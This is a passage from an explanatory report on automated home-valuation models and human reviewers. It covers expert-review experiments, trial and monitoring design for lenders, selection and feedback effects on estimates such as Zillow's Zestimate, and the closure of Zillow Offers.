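The experts rarely corrected the model's two large mistakes. It missed the price by about 21% for one apartment and by about 31.5% for another, which had sold unusually cheaply. Only four of the experts' 26 estimates for these two were within 15% of the price. On the other three apartments, the model was within 10%, but seven of the experts' 39 estimates missed by more than 15%. In total, the experts made 29 errors of more than 15% in condition C, compared with the 26 there would have been if they had all copied the model.

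The experts changed the model's estimate by more than 15% in ten cases, and eight of those changes made it worse. The two that improved it were both for the apartment that had sold cheaply. This is discouraging for anyone relying on reviewers to catch serious errors, although two apartments are a very small test.

#### Limits of the experiment

The study's main weakness is that each condition used different apartments, so nobody can separate the effect of the model's help from the difficulty of the properties. The researchers describe the study as exploratory and ran no conventional significance tests. The experts thought the model's estimate came from a person, which may have changed how they treated it. They also valued the apartments in May 2024, when they knew how the market had moved since the sales.

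The experiment also gave people little chance to add information of their own. The apartments were new or newly refurbished, and nobody inspected them. The result is therefore more relevant to desktop reviews of modern flats than to visits to old houses.

### An experiment on inconsistent estimates

Reviewers may also disagree, so a borrower's loan can depend partly on who reviews the valuation. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) tested ways to reduce this inconsistency in a study of 643 people who weren't property professionals. After a short tutorial, each person estimated the prices of 30 apartments in New York and then reviewed their estimates in one of five ways.

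One group reviewed the apartments one at a time without help, and a second did the same with an estimate from a statistical model. A third group reviewed random pairs. For the last two groups, software picked pairs that the person had probably ranked differently from most people. For example, someone who had valued apartment A at $600,000 and B at $900,000 might see the two side by side if most people would consider A more expensive. One of these two groups also saw a message pointing out the disagreement.

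| Method of review | Estimates changed | Average fall in error | Average fall in distance from the group's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, no help | 29% | $7,600 | $2,300 |
| One at a time, with the model's estimate | 67% | $104,900 | $122,200 |
| Random pairs | 29% | $400 | −$7,800 |
| Pairs with an unusual ranking | 39% | $33,100 | $26,500 |
| The same, with a message | 43% | $28,100 | $26,300 |

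The model's estimate helped most by far. The selected pairs also improved accuracy and consistency, and the message made no significant difference. Reviewing estimates alone or in random pairs did not significantly improve accuracy or consistency.

The software that selected the pairs learned from people's comparisons and didn't need any prices, so an office with few recent sales could use the same method to find files that a reviewer should reconsider. But the method steers people toward the majority's view, which is a disadvantage if one reviewer knows something the others don't.

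Reviewers can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, since they would agree perfectly if they all copied the same wrong estimate. The experiment also measured accuracy against asking prices instead of sale prices, and professionals would have had less room to improve. Its main tests compare people's estimates before and after the review, so they show that the model helped people but not that people improved on the model.

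### Information and noise

There are good reasons to expect reviewers both to improve a model's estimates and to make them worse. Conklin, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Appraisal and Gender*, note that appraisers can see a property's quality and condition, which an AVM may miss. They also describe appraisals as noisy, because appraisers use judgement to choose comparables, adjust their prices and weight them.

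The balance depends on how much the model doesn't know. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 6%. Unrecorded differences in condition cause errors of 4%, and everything else causes independent errors of about 4.5%:

√(4² + 4.5²) ≈ 6%

A reviewer who allowed perfectly for condition would reduce the total error to 4.5%. If the reviewer's adjustments contained random errors of 4%, the total would return to 6%, and the visit would not have made the valuation more accurate. For new flats, where condition might cause errors of only 1%, the same reviewer would raise the total from about 4.6% to 6%.

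This could explain why experiments disagree. Hemmer and colleagues report that in a real-estate appraisal task, people used information the model lacked, and together they and the model did better than either did alone. In Vienna, the experts had little such information, and they became less accurate because they departed far from the model's valuations in several cases.

It also suggests a way to keep the information and remove some of the noise. A reviewer who finds an extra bathroom can submit that fact and let the model calculate its effect, as Cook County's analysts do, instead of choosing a new value. Reviewers still need to adjust the value themselves for things the model can't use, such as a smell of damp or an awkward layout.

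### A fair trial in a lender's office

A lender should test one class of property at a time, because reviewers may help with old houses and do harm with modern flats. Suppose it suspects that review adds little for flats in large blocks. Purchase loans are the quickest way to test this, since the buyer and seller have already agreed a price. The trial could work as follows:

1. The office stores the model's estimate for each flat before the owner advertises it.
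2. A reviewer who can't see the asking price or the contract price follows the normal procedure, including the model's estimate, and records a final figure.
3. For a random third of the flats, a second reviewer records a value without seeing the model's estimate or the first reviewer's figure. All reviewers take turns in both roles.
4. An analyst compares the figures with the original contract price, because a low valuation may lead the buyer to negotiate a different one.

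The lender can then release the contract and complete the file in the usual way, so the trial doesn't affect the borrower's loan. The analyst can also test a formula at no extra cost by calculating a weighted average of the second reviewer's value and the model's estimate.

Withholding the model's estimate at random, as described in the previous section, is cheaper because it needs only one reviewer per file. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) provides a statistical method for comparing all three approaches with this design. Having two reviewers value the same flat costs more but removes the differences between properties that made the Vienna results hard to interpret.

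#### How many properties

Comparing the methods' average accuracy requires a moderate sample. If the difference between two methods' absolute errors on the same flat has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the office needs about 500 flats for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a percentage point.

Serious errors are rarer, so measuring them takes more cases. A small trial that finds no benefit from review doesn't show that dropping it would be acceptably safe. Medical researchers use "non-inferiority" trials to test whether such a change is safe enough. One example, cited in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), is the MASAI trial, which compared AI-supported breast screening with the standard method of two readings without AI.

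The office must decide in advance how much benefit it is willing to give up. In the earlier cost example, a review costs $150 and a serious error $20,000. Review therefore breaks even if it prevents 7.5 serious errors per 1,000 files, after subtracting any that reviewers create. Write b for the serious errors that reviewers removed, c for those they created and n for the number of flats. An approximate upper limit on the true net benefit, with 95% confidence, is

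[b − c + 1.645 × √(b + c)] / n

The office can justify dropping review if this limit is below 7.5 per 1,000. These are three possible results from 1,500 flats:

| Errors removed | Errors created | Net benefit per 1,000 | Upper limit per 1,000 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 2.0 | 5.3 | Drop routine review |
| 12 | 3 | 6.0 | 10.2 | Keep it, since the benefit may exceed the cost |
| 25 | 3 | 14.7 | 20.5 | Keep it, since it pays for itself |

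If reviewers really remove four serious errors per 1,000 flats and create two, a trial of about 1,200 flats would have an 80% chance of justifying the change. A sample of 1,500 is safer because the formula is only approximate when error counts are this small. Even if reviewers neither removed nor created any serious errors, the office would need 400 flats to rule out a benefit of 7.5 per 1,000.

The lender would do the 1,500 ordinary reviews anyway, and the 500 second reviews would add about $75,000 at $150 each. Using refinancing loans instead would take far longer, because the lender would need about 54,000 valuations to get 1,500 sales in nine months at Redfin's 2025 rate of turnover. A surveying firm that values 300 flats a year would need five years of purchase work, so it would do better to pool its results with other firms that use the same model.

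#### When to drop review

Even if total errors pass this test, the office should check overvaluations and undervaluations separately, since a fall in one can hide a rise in the other. The break-even point should include borrowers' losses as well as the office's own. The office should also confirm that the model alone has no larger average error than the model and reviewer together, and that the errors reviewers used to remove aren't concentrated in a few neighbourhoods. If these checks pass and neither the law nor the investor requires an appraisal, the office can replace routine review with dip samples.

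If reviewers are more accurate without the model's estimate, the office should hide it until they have finished. If the weighted average is more accurate than the reviewers' final figures, the office should collect the two values separately and combine them with the formula, while still asking reviewers to report wrong facts. These conclusions apply only to the class of property and the version of the model in the trial.

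## Watching the system after launch

A valuation system that has passed a fair trial can still go wrong in use. House prices may move away from those the model learned from, customers may accept only the estimates that favour them, and the model's own estimates may be fed back to it as new data. Sale prices often reveal these problems only months later, so an office also needs earlier warning signs.

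### A moving market

When prices fall and the estimates don't, more of the errors are overvaluations. Coverage also drops, but only slightly at first. The table extends the earlier example, in which 90% of prices were within 15% of the estimate and errors followed a bell curve.

| Fall in prices | Median gap between price and estimate | Coverage | Prices below the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90% | 5% |
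| 2% | −2% | 90% | 7% |
| 5% | −5% | 87% | 12% |
| 10% | −10% | 73% | 27% |

With 300 sales a month, measured coverage normally varies between about 87% and 93%, so an office that watched only coverage could easily miss a 5% fall in prices. The median gap normally varies by about 1.3 percentage points either way, so it would show the same fall in the first month of sales. When prices rise instead, the gap turns positive and borrowers bear the cost.

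### Customers who accept the favourable estimates

An owner usually has information about a house that the model lacks. Suppose a company offers to buy homes, and its offers are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 6%. If owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers above that, the accepted offers will be 4.8% too high on average. The company could test all its offers, find no bias, and still lose money on the homes it bought.

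Mortgage borrowers can choose in a similar way. If three lenders use unbiased models with independent errors of that size, the highest of the three estimates will be about 5% too high on average. A borrower who needs a large loan has good reason to pick the lender with the highest estimate.

Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, studied iBuyers, companies that use automated valuations to make quick offers for homes and then resell them. In sales from 2013 to 2018, iBuyers paid about 3.6% less than other buyers paid for similar homes, because some owners accepted less for a fast sale. The discount partly protected the companies from their own errors. They still avoided the homes that were hardest to price, and earned their lowest returns on the difficult homes they did buy.

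The researchers also simulated a market in which homes sold in about 30 days instead of the usual 90. A quick offer then lost most of its appeal, so few owners of good houses would accept a discount. About 80% of the homes that the simulated iBuyer bought after a favourable quality signal were of low quality. One of the researchers writes for Columbia Business School that a valuation error just above 5% can be enough to attract owners of problem properties.

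A lender can detect selection by comparing the estimates that customers accept with those they decline. Suppose the lender's estimates average 1% above a second model's for all applicants, but 4% above for those who take a loan. Applicants are then probably choosing the lender for its high valuations. This comparison doesn't require sale prices, but it can't detect defects that both models miss, such as a rotten porch. The lender therefore also needs to inspect a random sample of the accepted properties.

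### Estimates that influence later prices

A seller may use a published estimate to set an asking price, and the model may then be trained on that price. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, measured this effect for Zillow's Zestimate in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. High estimates and high prices often go together anyway, because both reflect the quality of the house. The researchers therefore used three 2019 updates to Zillow's software, which suddenly changed the estimates of most homes.

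A 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.733% on average. At a given asking price, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by only 0.081%, so most of the influence on the sale probably comes through the asking price. If the Zestimate for a $400,000 house was $20,000 too high, the owner would ask for about $14,700 more.

Zillow uses asking and sale prices to update its estimates for the same home and similar ones, so an error that influences those prices could spread. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical model in which this loop creates a self-fulfilling prophecy. In their own simulations the errors faded, partly because each step passed on only part of the error. If two steps each pass on 70%, about half the error is left. Errors on different homes also partly cancelled out. Prices after the pandemic emergency began in March 2020 fitted this result, since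 unusual differences between local markets disappeared within a few months.

This is good evidence about a public website, but a lender's own system could pass on much more of the error in each round of training if appraisers see the estimate and the developer trains the next model on their appraisals.

Published estimates have benefits too. NYU Stern's *Zillow's Zestimate* describes a study of 4,027 Pittsburgh listings in which Zestimates increased sellers' profits by 4.36% on average, mainly by reducing uncertainty about what a home was worth. But a Zestimate that was too low could reduce the sale price, and one that was too high could delay the sale.

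Feedback is hard to notice because it makes a model look more accurate. Zillow keeps an unpublished estimate that ignores the asking price, according to Legally Sociable's *It might not matter how wrong Zillow's price estimates are* (2024). In Austin, about 66% of these estimates were within 10% of the sale price, compared with 94% of the last published ones. A lender can keep a similar estimate. It can also withhold the model's figure at random and check whether appraisals agree with the model more often when appraisers have seen the figure.

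### The closure of Zillow Offers

Zillow entered the iBuyer business in 2018 with Zillow Offers, which bought homes, made some repairs and resold them. In November 2021 Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

Zillow needed to predict what each home would sell for three to six months later, which is harder than estimating its value today. Zillow (2021) told investors that it had wanted to earn a steady return from making quick sales possible, without betting on house prices, and had aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even. A spokesperson said the Zestimate was only "a starting point" for offers, according to CNN Business' *Zillow's home-buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI*. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 lists the Zestimate's median error as 7.26% for homes that weren't on the market. Errors on individual homes can largely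 cancel out over thousands of purchases, but a forecast that is too high for the whole market affects every purchase.

#### What people could change

Much of the detail about staff decisions comes from investors who sued Zillow. According to their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), pricing experts originally adjusted the estimate before the company made an initial offer. A renovation team then inspected the house, and Zillow subtracted the cost of repairs.

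In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as the initial offer in some markets, without a pricing expert. The investors allege that Zillow then missed its purchasing targets, partly because its models underestimated how fast prices were rising. Managers responded with "overlays", which raised offers above the models' and analysts' figures. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, gives the alleged increase as 4% to 8% on average. The court's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024) adds the allegation that purchases more than doubled in one quarter.

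These claims remain allegations. The court had to assume they were true when it refused to dismiss most of the case in 2022. In June 2026 Zillow (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the case after losing an appeal over whether the investors could sue as a group.

#### The losses

Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. At that rate, an error that took four months to show up in resale prices would affect nearly 13,000 purchases. Zillow reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million that quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for.

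The company expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. But homes sold for more than it had forecast, and Zillow (2022) recorded a further reduction of only $93 million. Before interest, it still lost an average of $24,738 on each home it sold that quarter, or about 6% of revenue. For the whole year, the division that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax, including staff and other running costs.

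#### Competing explanations

Zillow blamed unpredictable prices. Its chief executive said the company's errors had been "far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman, *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout*, 2021). Resale prices in the fourth quarter were better than expected, which supports him because it shows that the company's forecasts could also be too low.

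But the market can't explain everything, because competitors faced the same one. Redfin began lowering its offers in March 2021, expecting price growth to slow. The homes it sold in the third quarter went for an average of 101.1% of the forecast price (RealTrends, 2021). Redfin sold only 388 homes that quarter, so it could choose more carefully than a company buying thousands.

Buchak and colleagues think conditions in 2021 favoured sellers who could exploit valuation errors. In June 2021, the typical home in about 67% of American metropolitan areas found a buyer in under 30 days, compared with 5% of areas a year earlier. Their model implies that iBuyers should have bought fewer homes in such a market. Other iBuyers appear to have cut back in late 2021, while Zillow kept expanding. Knight, who leads work on AI at RICS, similarly suggests that Zillow's estimates may have been accurate overall,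 but that sellers mostly accepted the offers that were bad for the company.

Zillow's published check couldn't have revealed whether the company was overpaying for the homes it bought. The complaint quotes an executive as saying in February 2021 that homes whose owners had declined an offer were selling for within 1% of it. Only about 10% of serious sellers accepted. If offers were 0.5% too low on the other 90% and 5% too high on the homes Zillow bought, the average offer would have been almost exactly right.

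The alleged overlays are the simplest explanation for overpaying on so many homes at once. The alleged increase of 4% to 8% is far outside the 2% target and about as large as the later loss per home, although that loss also includes repairs and selling costs. A shortage of contractors added to the losses by leaving homes unsold for longer. The causes could have reinforced each other, since higher offers attract more sellers, which creates more repair work.

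Public records can't show how much each cause contributed. A company could work this out from its own files if it stored the model's estimate, the expert's change, any overlay, the forecast of price growth and the repair budget as separate figures for every home.

### A monitoring plan for 1,000 valuations a month

Suppose a lender values 1,000 homes a month, 400 for purchases and 600 for refinancing. At Redfin's 2025 turnover rate, only about 17 of the 600 refinanced homes would sell within nine months. Even when a home sells, completing and recording the sale can take two or three months.

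The lender can get more sale prices by also valuing homes that aren't its customers'. Each month it runs the model on the same random panel of 100,000 homes and stores the estimates. About 300 of these homes will sell in a typical month, which is enough to detect a change in the market. The lender can't detect selection from the panel alone, because the owners of these homes never asked it for a loan, so it has to compare the panel with its own cases.

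For purchases, the lender receives the contract price with the application. That price is a useful early check on the model if the lender compares it with an estimate made before the home went on sale. Buyers who win a bidding contest may have overpaid, so the normal gap between price and estimate won't be exactly zero. The lender should measure that gap over several stable months, then watch for changes.

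| Monthly check | Cases | Delay | Review more | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median gap between contract price and estimate | 400 | Days | 2 points from normal | 5 points from normal |
| Median gap between sale price and estimate, panel | About 300 | 2 to 3 months | 2 points from normal | 5 points from normal |
| Coverage of 90% ranges, panel | About 300 | 2 to 3 months | Below 86% | Below 80% |
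| Serious errors in a dip sample | 150 | 1 to 2 weeks | 7 or more | 10 or more |
| Extra gap from a second model on accepted loans | All accepted loans | About a month | 2 points | After inspections confirm overvaluation |

These thresholds are examples, and a lender should adjust them to its own errors and loan limits. If 2% of valuations normally contain a serious error, a monthly sample of 150 will contain seven or more of them by chance about once every two and a half years. If the rate rises to 6%, each sample has about an 80% chance of containing seven or more, provided the checkers recognise every error. At $150 a file, the sample costs $22,500 a month, so a lender might instead check 50 files a month and pool three months of results, which would delay the warning.

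Other signs appear sooner but are harder to interpret. If sellers are cutting asking prices and homes are taking longer to sell, sale prices may soon fall. A sudden increase in rural homes or missing floor areas means the model is valuing cases unlike those in its tests. If reviewers' first figures start to fall below the model's, the reviewers may have noticed a change that the sale records don't yet show. But reviewers also rely on past sales, so their agreement with the model doesn't prove that the market is stable.

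The lender should repeat the checks by area and type of property, and allow for chance. If it watches 20 groups and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, it should expect an average of one false alarm a month. For a small group, it could send files to reviewers after one bad month and stop using the model only after two in a row.

#### What a halt means and who can order it

During a halt, the lender stops relying on the model for the affected homes and orders appraisals instead. It also rechecks recent approvals for loans it hasn't yet made. Borrowers shouldn't lose an application because the lender's software has failed, although some will have to wait longer.

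The software should halt the model automatically when a result crosses the threshold. The head of risk should also be able to halt it at any time, and any reviewer should be able to stop a single file. Nobody whose pay depends on the number of loans should be able to prevent or end a halt. To restart the model, the head of risk should need a written explanation of the fault and a new test on recent sales, with approval from someone who didn't build the model.

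The same people should control blanket adjustments, because these can do as much damage as a faulty model. Each adjustment should have a written reason, a maximum size and an expiry date. An increase made in May to keep up with fast-rising prices could cause overpayment by September.

The lender also has to plan for the extra work during a halt. Ten reviewers who each complete two full valuations a day would finish about 400 a month, well short of 1,000. Without outside appraisers on call, managers would be under strong pressure to end the halt early.

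### Retraining on reviewers' corrections

A developer who uses reviewers' overrides to improve the model is working from a biased sample. Reviewers mostly see the files that the routing rule flags, so their corrections give little information about ordinary homes. Their final figures also tend to be too close to the model's, and pressure to complete loans can push their corrections upward.

Files without an override can be worse training data. If the developer treats every accepted estimate as the true value, any mistake that reviewers missed will be recorded as correct.

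Suppose a house is worth $340,000 and the model values it at $400,000. The reviewer first arrives at the correct figure, then moves three-quarters of the way to the model's estimate and settles on $385,000. If the next version of the model learns that value and the reviewer behaves the same way, the reviewer settles on $373,750. After four rounds, about $19,000 of the original $60,000 error is left. If the reviewer copies the model's estimate each time, the error stays at $60,000.

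Retraining on sale prices and verified facts, such as a measured floor area, is safer. Where sales are scarce, the developer can use the first figures reviewers gave without having seen the model's estimate, but must correct for how the office chose those files. If reviewers value every flagged file and a random 5% of the others, each unflagged file they value should count 20 times as much as a flagged one.

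Overrides are still useful as warnings. Ten corrections for missing extensions in one district suggest that its property records are out of date, and updating the records would also help owners whose files nobody reviewed.

### Checking that reviewers can still value alone

Reviewers who spend most of their time checking estimates get little practice at valuing a home from scratch. Any loss of skill may stay hidden while the model works well, because the final figures remain accurate. It becomes a problem when the model is wrong or the lender stops using it.

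The office can detect the loss from the files in which it randomly withholds the estimate. If ten reviewers each value four such homes a month, the office gets 120 unaided valuations a quarter. Suppose the size of their errors averages 8%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. A rise in the team's average to 10% would usually be noticeable from one quarter to the next, once enough of the homes have sale prices. One reviewer's 12 valuations a quarter are too few to show a change of that size, so the office should assess individuals over a year or more. It should also compare the reviewers' errors with the model's on the same homes, in case the homes have become harder to value.

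Average error can stay the same while reviewers become less useful. After seeing thousands of estimates, they may start making the same mistakes as the model even when they can't see its figure. The office should track the correlation between reviewers' unaided errors and the model's. In the earlier example of combining two estimates, a rise in this correlation from 0 to 0.5 removed almost all the benefit of adding the reviewer's figure.

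Reviewers can practise easily on old files with known sale prices. They can value a home using only what people knew on the original date, then check their valuation against the sale price right away. New recruits need this most, because they may never have valued homes without a model. The office should have them value old files without one before they begin reviewing, and use the results as a baseline for measuring later changes.
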